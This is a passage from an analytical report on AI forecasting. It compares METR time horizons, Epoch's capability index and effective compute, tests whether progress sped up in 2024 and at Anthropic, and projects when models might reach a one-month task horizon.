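| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 100 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 120 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 203 minutes |

The formula is accurate to within about a quarter of a doubling for all five OpenAI models. It is too low by 0.5 to 1.2 doublings for the three Claude models.

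An index predicts the horizon better than most single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tried to fit each of their 38 benchmarks to the horizon separately, but 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. The median R² for the other 18 was 0.62, against 0.85 for the index. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, though on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, had a negative R² on the held-out models, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing those models' average horizon. This was surprising for a coding test and may have been due to the small sample. Donahue later got an R² of 0.86 from the same benchmark with 14 models, but that figure measures the fit to those models, not how well the benchmark predicts new ones.

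The slope of the conversion is probably more reliable than its level. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28–47%. If every horizon rose by 40%, the constant in the formula would go from −4.58 to −4.24, and the 3.69 would stay the same. A forecaster could still trust the number of index points per doubling, but would have to adjust every threshold derived from the formula.

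The slope also varies with the sample. Among the recent models in Donahue's table, each doubling corresponds to about 11 points on an index that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 35 points apart. The ECI puts them 20 points apart, so 11 points on that index is equivalent to six or seven ECI points, while the older formula implies about 4.5. The comparison is rough because Donahue used scores that companies reported for their own models, except for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the comparison is right, a forecaster who uses the older formula expects too many doublings from each ECI point.

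### Inferring task length from model results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested the same link on individual tasks. They collected records of which models had solved which tasks and estimated a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model, using the same kind of logistic equation as the ECI. They then compared the difficulties with the human times for METR's 170 tasks:

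log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The R² was 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty was associated with 2.26 times as much human time. Anyone can use the fitted line to estimate how long a task would take a person, based on which models solve it.

Liu and colleagues expected a straight line because ability and the logarithm of the time horizon both seem to rise steadily over the years. That argument is weak on its own, since two things can both rise steadily without being closely related. The regression is stronger evidence because it compares tasks, which, unlike models, don't come in order of date. If tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, a shared trend over time can't be the explanation.

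Liu and colleagues also checked the estimates on tasks outside METR's set. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time the first human team took to solve the challenge, but the estimates explained less than half of the variation among challenges (R² = 0.45). On SWE-bench Verified, where people had sorted the tasks into four bands of expected length, the median estimate rose from each band to the next. On both sets, the method did better than asking Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 to guess the time from a description of the task.

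The difficulty estimates are robust to missing results. Liu and colleagues had results for 51% of all pairs of models and tasks. After they deleted half of these results, the new estimates still had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the originals.

Tasks that no model can solve are a harder problem, because the results show that these tasks are difficult but not how difficult. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of the Cybench test for this reason. A forecaster trying to date a one-month milestone most needs the lengths of these tasks.

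### From compute to the other two scales

To connect compute with the index, Ho and colleagues looked for models that had been trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. They found three such families, all from Meta, with four models each. Within a family, they fitted:

C = k ln F + b

F is training compute and b is the quality of the training methods. Models in the same family share the same methods, so their raw compute and effective compute rise by the same factor. The slope k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, and averaged 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 to the index score at the average slope, about 0.28 at the lowest and about 0.46 at the highest.

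Substituting this line into the formula for the time horizon connects all three scales:

time horizon = exp(3.69(k ln F + b) − 4.58) = constant × F^(3.69k)

With k at 0.168, the horizon is proportional to effective compute to the power 0.62. The three families give powers from 0.44 to 0.74, and the resulting compute estimates diverge quickly as the horizon grows. Making the horizon ten times as long takes about 23 times as much effective compute at a power of 0.74, 41 times at 0.62 and 180 times at 0.44.

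Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, went from compute to time horizon without using an index. Their theory first assumes that the horizon depends only on effective compute, so that:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The theory assumes that better algorithms come from experiments and that compute limits experiments. Under the standard economic model of research, algorithmic efficiency soon grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a company's research compute, the horizon's growth rate is γ times a constant times the growth rate of that compute.

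Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If γ is constant, the horizon is a power of effective compute, as in the relation derived through the index.

The conclusion assumes that neither human nor AI researchers are the bottleneck, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is contestable. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human labor makes little difference. AI labor could matter much more, because AI systems might improve algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips, a feedback loop that the assumption rules out. The argument also assumes that the horizon has grown at a constant rate, and a speed-up since 2024 would weaken it.

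Whitfill and colleagues then tested whether γ is constant in two model families, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba. They plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute and fitted a single slope to all 30 points, allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels. It was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

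This test is less direct than it looks, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran Llama on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does. Each model contributes one point per benchmark, so the 30 points represent far fewer than 30 models.

The points level off at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained its small and large Llama 3 models on the same text, so the largest ones had little data for their size. After Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the fit improved to 94.9%. The fit was better still, at 97.2%, for a curve on which γ falls as compute grows. If that curve is right, each further doubling of the horizon takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

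The direct slope of 0.45 is near the bottom of the range derived through the index. It almost matches the 0.44 from LLaMA 3.1, one of the two families in the direct test. The match may be partly luck, since Ho and colleagues didn't adjust for the shortage of data, and they are somewhat suspicious of their LLaMA 3.1 slope because they can't explain why it is so low.

The derived power of 0.62 may also be too high, because it combines a slope from models with the same training methods and a slope from models whose methods differ. Between 2023 and 2025, companies increasingly trained models to work through long tasks, which probably lengthened their horizons more than it raised their scores on ordinary tests. Adding compute without changing the methods wouldn't produce that extra gain in horizon. Both approaches imply that the horizon grows more slowly than effective compute, but they don't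 estimate the power precisely enough for long projections.

### Predictions made before the measurement

Fitting the time horizons of past models is easier than predicting a new model's. In February 2026, one forecaster tried to estimate the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out on the same day. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI's method, re-estimated every model's capability, and fitted the logarithm of the horizon to those estimates for eight recent models, giving more weight to the stronger ones.

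The two new models had only one benchmark in common, a test of work in a computer terminal on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. Opus still got a much higher predicted horizon, mainly because of an excellent score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The forecaster didn't trust this prediction because he or she suspected that the companies had published their most flattering scores. The forecaster's own guesses were 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

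Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. When a model does unexpectedly well on a test, the statistical fit can treat the model as stronger or the test as easier. Few models had taken ARC-AGI-2, so this one result made the test look considerably easier, and Opus's score on it counted for less. After the refit, Codex was slightly ahead of Opus, even though nothing about either model had changed, and Gemini led both with a predicted 11 hours.

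METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus and 5.8 for Codex. The first version of the fit correctly put Opus ahead, but the version with more data did not. The forecaster's own guess also put Opus ahead, but only slightly, when its measured horizon was twice as long. The prediction changed between versions before METR's result entered the comparison, so errors in METR's figures can't explain the change. Those figures are uncertain, though, and Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

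#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. It also published the model's score on the AECI, an internal version of the ECI that uses mostly private benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with the public index.

METR's horizons had correlated well with the AECI for earlier models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated from this correlation that Mythos would have a horizon of around 40 hours at 50% reliability and 6 hours at 80%. Donahue used the scores Anthropic had reported on public benchmarks and got about 16 hours at 50% and a little under 3 hours at 80%. Another forecaster assumed that growth in the horizon had sped up as much as growth in the AECI had in Anthropic's steepest estimate, and got 87 hours.

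METR estimated at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. That interval is compatible with both 16 and 40 hours, but 87 looks too high. However, METR calls its results above 16 hours unreliable, and Todd notes that the longest task took people only 30 hours. METR therefore could not have confirmed a prediction of 40 hours, even if it was correct. The 80% horizon would be a better test, because METR has more tasks lasting 3 to 6 hours than tasks lasting 40.

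The estimates of 16 and 40 hours differ partly because they use the AECI scores differently. An outside conversion of the AECI to the public scale put Mythos at about 161, or 11 points above GPT-5. Under Epoch AI's rule of about 5 points per doubling, that is 2.2 doublings of GPT-5's 203-minute horizon, or about 16 hours. Todd estimated 40 hours by comparing the same AECI scores directly with METR's results.

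Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, which require a model to act over many steps, while mathematics has more influence on high scores in the public index. If so, the AECI should be better at predicting the time horizon and worse at predicting most other things. The conversion to the public scale may also contain an error. Todd had heard that Anthropic gave the fixed score of 130 to the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch gives it to the original, and that this made Anthropic's numbers too high.

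### The second dimension of skill

In the table of eight models, OpenAI's models had about the horizons their scores implied, but Claude models had longer ones. A single index can't capture this difference.

Burnham's "Claudiness" is the same kind of pattern, found by applying principal components analysis to benchmark results alone. This method finds the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation. The first was roughly general capability, and the second was Claudiness, or strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Models in the sample with higher general scores therefore did not tend to have more or less Claudiness.

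A conversion that allowed for both would have an extra term:

log(time horizon) = a + bC + dS

C is general capability, S is the second skill and d is how much that skill matters for METR's tasks. The ordinary conversion leaves S out, so if S rises, the predicted logarithm is wrong by d times the increase.

Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 167.7 on Donahue's index and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 167.6, so the regression predicted a horizon of about 5 hours for both. But Muse Spark's strengths were in images, health questions and competitive programming. It beat the newer Opus 4.6 on 10 of 19 benchmarks and lost to it on the long coding and terminal tasks that most resemble METR's. This makes it hard to believe that Muse Spark and Opus 4.5 have the same horizon.

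How much Claudiness matters also depends on the index. Ho and colleagues put o3 a quarter of a unit above Claude Opus 4, which their formula converts to a horizon 2.5 times as long. Donahue's index rates the two models equal, and METR measured horizons of 120 minutes for o3 and 100 minutes for Opus 4. Companies choose which results to publish, and Anthropic may publish more of the coding results that predict METR's measure. If so, an index built from companies' own reports could convert to horizons more accurately for reasons largely unrelated to how well it measures general ability.

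Liu and colleagues found the same disagreement. Epoch's index ranked Gemini 3 Pro first among the models then available, while theirs ranked Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of it. They suspect that the choice of benchmarks explains the difference. METR's horizons were 3.7 hours for Gemini and 4.9 hours for Opus, which matches the order in Liu and colleagues' index. However, their index had an advantage in matching METR's results because it includes METR's own tasks.

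### Why a close fit to past models isn't enough

Nearly every conversion here has an R² above 0.8, but much of that fit comes from AI models having improved at almost everything, so it is weaker support for the conversions than it appears.

Suppose that an index and the logarithm of the horizon both rise steadily, at a pace equal to two doublings a year. Each model departs from both trends at random, typically by half a doubling, and the two departures are unrelated. The index then contains no information about a model's horizon except a hint about when the model came out. For models spread evenly over T years, the R² between the two measures would be:

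R² = (V / (V + 0.25))², where V = T² / 3

R² is 0.96 over six years but only 0.33 over one year, although the relation between the measures is the same. METR's measurements run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in its own correlations.

Comparing models from the same week removes most of this effect. Donahue's table contains two useful pairs. In August 2025, GPT-5 came out two days after Claude Opus 4.1 and scored 11.4 points higher, which predicts a horizon about twice as long. METR's measurements matched this, at 203 minutes for GPT-5 and 100 for Opus 4.1. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 3.2 points above GPT-5.3 Codex, which predicts a horizon about 20% longer, but its measured horizon was about 105% longer. The index therefore contains information about the horizon, but two pairs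 are very little evidence, and the second shows that a small difference in score can predict the difference in horizon poorly.

Even when two scales are related, a curve fitted to the data may have the wrong shape beyond it. Donahue fitted six curves to the same 19 models and used each to make a prediction for Mythos, whose score was about 10 points above the highest in the sample.

| Curve | R² on past models | Predicted horizon for Mythos |
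|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.906 | 10.1 hours |
| Straight line | 0.946 | 15.9 hours |
| Quadratic | 0.959 | 27.1 hours |
| Sigmoid | 0.970 | 11.8 hours |
| Two straight lines | 0.972 | 16.8 hours |
| Cubic | 0.978 | 7.7 hours |

The curve that fits best gives the lowest prediction, and METR's result makes it the least believable of the six. It fits best largely because it is more flexible and can follow chance variation in the sample more closely. The highest and lowest predictions differ by 1.8 doublings when the curves are extrapolated by only 10 points, and predicting a milestone several doublings away would require extrapolating much further.

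A better check is to leave some models out of the fit. Ho and colleagues did this with one random split. Donahue did it a thousand times on the recent models, and the middle 90% of the predictions for Mythos ran from 14.5 to 21.5 hours. That range is narrower than the range across the curves because every split used a straight line. Leaving out past models tests whether the line depends on a few of them, but not whether future models will follow a line, because the omitted models come from the same years and the same training methods as the rest.

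Uncertainty in the horizon estimates limits what anyone can learn from a new model. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Almost any sensible conversion from another scale would fall within that interval. METR narrowed it to between 2.7 and 10.7 hours with a larger set of tasks, but the interval for the later Opus 4.6 was wide again.

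The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 should help, and their update also includes METR's own composite index, the MCI. But the lengths of those tasks are estimates, so a conversion that matches the resulting horizons could be reproducing an error in the estimates. Inferring the lengths from model results, as in BRIDGE, would make the test circular, because that method assumes the relation between difficulty and human time continues unchanged. A reliable test still requires paying experts to spend weeks on the same task.

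## How fast each scale is rising

The doubling time of the time horizon has fallen in successive reports from about seven months to about four, and then to 3.6. These figures cover different years and different tasks, so the drop may not reflect steady acceleration. The yearly gain on the ECI likewise depends on where a forecaster places the break in the trend, and the growth of effective compute depends on an efficiency gain that nobody can observe directly.

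### The time horizon

The seven-month doubling time came from a line fitted to the best models from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and compared doubling times on the old and new sets.

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | New 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

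(Both figures in the first row use the original measurements for models from before 2023, which METR did not test again.)

The often-quoted doubling time of "about four months" is the 131 days in the second row. On the new tasks, starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Switching from the old tasks to the new ones shortens it by about a fifth in the later periods, mostly without any change in the models.

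The switch made the line steeper because it lowered the measured horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the measured trend differs slightly because the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Its 95% confidence interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days.

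The lengths of the long tasks are another source of error. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that take people eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the rest. If the estimates were 50% too high for long tasks and correct for short ones, recent models would be credited with 0.6 doublings too many. Over two years, this would make a true doubling time of 3.9 months look like 3.6, a much smaller effect than that of the choice of starting year.

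The latest doubling time is the 3.6 months that Faisal relayed. It falls between 131 days (4.3 months) and 89 days (2.9 months), so it isn't evidence of a further speed-up since January. A post on the forum GreaterWrong, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, had already given a doubling time of about 3.5 months, based on models released in 2024 and 2025. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The post also included a scenario in which growth fell back to the old pace by the end of 2026, but there is no sign of that in the latest figure.

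The fast pace also seems to have held for tasks as long as a working week, although Kinniment and colleagues had to rely on estimated task lengths.

All these rates describe tasks with checkable answers. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, which is some reason to expect a similar pace elsewhere. Judgment may be an exception, because training by trial and error is harder where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. In the November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported. That single result doesn't show how fast models are improving at judgment, which would take repeated tests to measure.

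### The composite index

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, those rates correspond to doubling times of 7.5 months and 4 months. These match METR's figures well, partly because the conversion is based on many of the same models.

Epoch AI compared the two scales directly and found that progress sped up by 90% on the ECI in April 2024 and by 40% on the time horizon in October 2024. A 40% speed-up would shorten a seven-month doubling time only to five months.

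The April date also fits poorly with the usual explanation, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The date may be early because a sudden jump in scores can shift the apparent break. Suppose the index rose by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 2.5 points, and then rose by 14 points a year. The second line, extended backwards, meets the first in April, about five months before the jump. A fit that forces the two lines to join would therefore put the break near April, even though the change happened in September.

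Epoch AI also fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and found that the best reasoning models gained about 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models about 6. The best non-reasoning score rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, a rate of 9.5 points a year. That is faster than 6, but much closer to the old overall pace of 8 than to the new one of 15, so non-reasoning models seem to have sped up only a little, if at all.

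The two descriptions give nearly the same current rate, 14 or 15 points a year, but differ about the past. If reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as a steeper slope, a single straight line fitted across 2024 will include the jump in its yearly rate and extend it into the future.

The public index shows no second break of similar size. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 166, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were tied for first. The rise from 150 to 166 works out to about 13 points a year, and the rise to the top two models' scores was somewhat faster. If the pace had doubled to 30 points a year after Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, the best public models would have passed 180 by October 2026.

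### Effective compute

The physical part of effective compute is fairly easy to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024.

Growth in algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate. Central estimates of the yearly gain include factors of about 3.5, 5 and 6, while estimates from individual model families range from 1 (no gain) to 50.

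The central estimates are close together on a logarithmic scale. With physical compute growing 4.5-fold a year, they give total growth of 1.2, 1.35 and 1.43 orders of magnitude a year. The extreme estimates give 0.65 and 2.35, so reaching a given threshold could take almost four times as long under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

Effective compute doesn't work well as an independent check on whether progress sped up in 2024, because researchers infer efficiency from performance. For example, at Ho and colleagues' slope for models trained with fixed methods, a gain of 8 ECI points a year requires effective compute to grow about 7-fold a year, and a gain of 15 points requires about 42-fold. Whitfill and colleagues found that companies' research compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2019 to 2025. If training compute also kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the yearly efficiency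 gain would have had to rise from 1.6-fold to more than 9-fold.

The calculation attributes the whole speed-up to efficiency gains because it allows for no other cause, although no one observed researchers becoming that much more inventive. Some of the speed-up probably shouldn't be counted as efficiency. Reasoning models use extra computation each time they answer, which training compute leaves out, and the slope comes from Meta's Llama models, which predate the way reasoning models are trained.

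Larger training runs alone don't explain the break in the horizon trend, which matters for forecasts that use compute as their scale. If effective compute grows 16- to 27-fold a year, the horizon's old pace of about threefold a year implies that the horizon grows as effective compute to the power of about 0.4. The recent tenfold pace implies a power of 0.7 to 0.8. A forecaster has to decide whether the same growth in effective compute now lengthens the horizon more than it used to or whether effective compute itself is growing faster, and the trends alone can't settle that.

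### Epoch's test on four metrics

Anyone who chooses a starting year after looking at a chart can find a speed-up in it. In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to avoid this by comparing how well different curves, fitted only to earlier results, predicted later ones. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index it built from several tests, and a similar index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark.

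Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how far its predictions missed the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Epoch had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

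They also checked whether the results depended on how they prepared the data. One version used only models that set a new record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two others filled in the days between records, so that a burst of frequent releases wouldn't count as faster progress. They also removed single observations, or blocks containing a tenth of the days, to see whether a different curve would fit best.

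On three of the four metrics, there was strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On the fourth metric, WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best.

This is stronger evidence than a bend in a chart, but weaker than three independent confirmations, because the metrics cover many of the same models, the ECI includes mathematics tests, and all three mostly measure programming and mathematics. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. A six-month test also can't reliably distinguish a steeper straight line from a curve that keeps bending upwards.

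Epoch AI suggests WeirdML V2 may be different because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies haven't focused their recent training on working under such limits. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break would be hard to detect.

### Could the tests have bent both curves?

Lewis has suggested another explanation for the apparent speed-up. Newer benchmarks and METR's longer tasks may separate models more sharply than the older ones did. If so, models improving at a steady rate would show larger gains on both scales once the best of them reached the newer tests.

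Suppose that true ability rises by one unit a year, and that each unit adds 8 points to a score below some level of ability and 15 points above it. The score will rise nearly twice as fast once the best model passes that level. If the time horizon has a similar bend at the same level, both scales will seem to speed up together, and the relationship between them will stay linear. We therefore can't rule out a shared artefact just because the two scales agree.

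Such artefacts do occur. METR's change of tasks made growth since 2024 look more than 20% faster, which is over half of the 40% speed-up that Epoch AI found in the time horizon. WeirdML V2 also fits the artefact explanation, since it is a single benchmark and its trend didn't speed up.

However, an artefact of this kind depends on a model's capability, not its release date, so weaker models should also start improving faster when they reach the same level later. The best non-reasoning models passed the scores at which the overall trend had accelerated, but they kept improving at 9.5 points a year. This evidence is suggestive at best, because their scores are uncertain by several points and the period is only nine months.

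The companies' separate records also suggest that the faster rise came from a new training method rather than a bend in the scale. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running collection of comments that now covers 2026, breaks the ECI down by company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, although its Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been level with the best models in 2024. A bend in the scale should have affected both companies at about the same score, whereas a new training method would affect each company when it adopted the method at scale.

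The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 human minutes gives a further reason to doubt that the artefact explains everything. A model should be able to lengthen its horizon quickly in that range. Yet the horizon went only from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 7 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024. From o1 in December 2024 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it went from 39 minutes to 719. That is a doubling every 3.3 months, beyond the easy stretch. Correcting for the flat range would therefore make progress before mid-2024 look slower still compared with progress since. (It may explain part of the very rapid rise from 7 to 39 minutes in between.)

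A refit of the kind Lewis discussed, using only benchmarks that existed before 2024, would give better evidence. If the break disappeared, the newer benchmarks would be the likely cause. But today's models get nearly full marks on many old tests, which flattens the top of the scale and could hide a real speed-up. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks would avoid this if it were hard enough for the models of 2026 but included some tasks that the models of 2023 could solve. Testing old models on new tasks helps for the same reason, if they can solve enough of them to get a meaningful score.

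On present evidence, a real change in 2024 seems more likely than not. Its size is much less certain, and the tests may well make it look larger than it was.

### A second speed-up at Anthropic?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives evidence of another speed-up, this time inside one company, and draws on access that outside evaluators rarely get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure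 were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal index. METR estimates that it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the result is less certain than the interval suggests. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because companies differ in how closely they tune their models to benchmarks.

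In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. Including unreleased internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes the single-jump explanation hard to defend.

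dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a smaller change of slope, to 1.63 times as steep afterwards, and found that this still matched the data quite well. If there was a jump, a forecaster should extend the new slope but not the jump. dprkay also suspects that some of the internal models are early versions of public ones, because their dates match. If so, the extra points are less independent than they look.

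Anthropic's April analysis shows how easily one new model can distort a rate. When the company put the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. When it put the break at Opus 4.6, just before Mythos, growth rose to 67.4 points a year. METR's later estimate, which uses more models, is close to the lower figure.

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz reads this as a sign that METR's full case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organisations with significant uncertainty, so it would be a mistake to treat it as decisive.

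#### Why Anthropic's pace might have doubled

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI contributes a factor of 1.7, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic each had one twofold speed-up, about a year apart, and nobody attributed OpenAI's to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024. Anthropic's may be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving later. On this account, the industry as a whole hasn't doubled its pace twice. Anthropic has caught up and then taken over part of the lead.

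This account fits both the lack of a second break in the public ECI and METR's lower estimate for all developers. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the speed-up of late 2025. But the 80% figure refers to the acceleration in October 2026, and the causes could have changed by then. METR's staff also saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not.

If Anthropic only adopted a better training method, its pace should settle at about twice the old one, as OpenAI's did. If AI models are speeding up the research, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, and other companies with equally capable models should speed up too.

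#### The steady index at Google DeepMind

In its October report, Google DeepMind described no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

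Both companies had a new model that scored above their old trend. Anthropic's later models stayed on a steeper path, while DeepMind had no later models to compare and treated its newest model's high score as an exception. One model is too few to tell whether the score is an exception or the start of a steeper trend. The two companies' indices also contain different tests, which could partly explain a steady rise on one and a faster rise on the other.

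DeepMind's message had changed by the end of November. Morris (2026) interviewed the company's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in a Financial Times article that Al Bayan published in Arabic under a headline meaning "DeepMind: our AI models are improving themselves". The News International, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), reported that Kavukcuoglu called self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. His claim can be consistent with a steady index, because if each advance takes more work than the last, AI could be doing a growing share of that work while the pace stays the same. But it makes the October report weaker evidence that AI wasn't helping.

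#### Slower growth on real work

AI capability appears to be rising more slowly in everyday work inside the companies than on benchmarks. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extended trend would predict. For 1 September, Naam used the ECI to infer an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

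Four months is a short period for estimating growth, and the 26.7-hour figure is itself a conversion from the ECI. An 80% horizon on real work is also unusually sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information or an unclear request. If 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon could stay very short while its skill improved quickly. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive because the model would need to succeed on only 59% of the others. Tracking both horizons over the same months would help show whether skill or working conditions were limiting the models.

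## One milestone dated on three scales

The milestone in this example is a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The starting point is Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. The milestone is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away.

On the time-horizon scale, the rest is one multiplication. At seven months per doubling, 3.8 doublings take 26.6 months and end in April 2028.

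By Epoch AI's rule of about 5 ECI points per doubling, 3.8 doublings equal about 19 points on the index. At 15 points a year, the best models would gain those in about 15 months, by May 2027.

Under the central conversion, the horizon grows as effective compute to the power 0.62, so a horizon 13.9 times as long needs 13.9^(1/0.62), or about 70 times, as much effective compute. The growth rate comes from *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a METR research note of February 2026 in which Thomas Kwa assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves 5-fold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, though he calls the inputs "basically educated guesses". Together, these rates make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. A 70-fold increase therefore takes ln 70 / ln 13 = 1.66 years, which dates the milestone to October 2027.

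Public models have not reached the milestone. According to the report that Faisal relayed, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, or 40 hours, which is just over two doublings short of 167 hours. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models, so it can't show whether an unreleased model has reached the milestone.

The table shows projections for the milestone from both models. The projection for GPT-6 Astra starts in October 2026, when the model was already on Epoch's index. Starting from METR's update in late November would add less than two months. These projections are new calculations from published rates and conversions, not published forecasts.

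| Scale | Rate and conversion | Equivalent doubling time | Date from Opus 4.6 | Date from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Trend since 2019 | 7.0 months | April 2028 | December 2027 |
| Time horizon | Recent trend, rounded | 4.0 months | May 2027 | June 2027 |
| Time horizon | Latest reported trend | 3.6 months | March 2027 | May 2027 |
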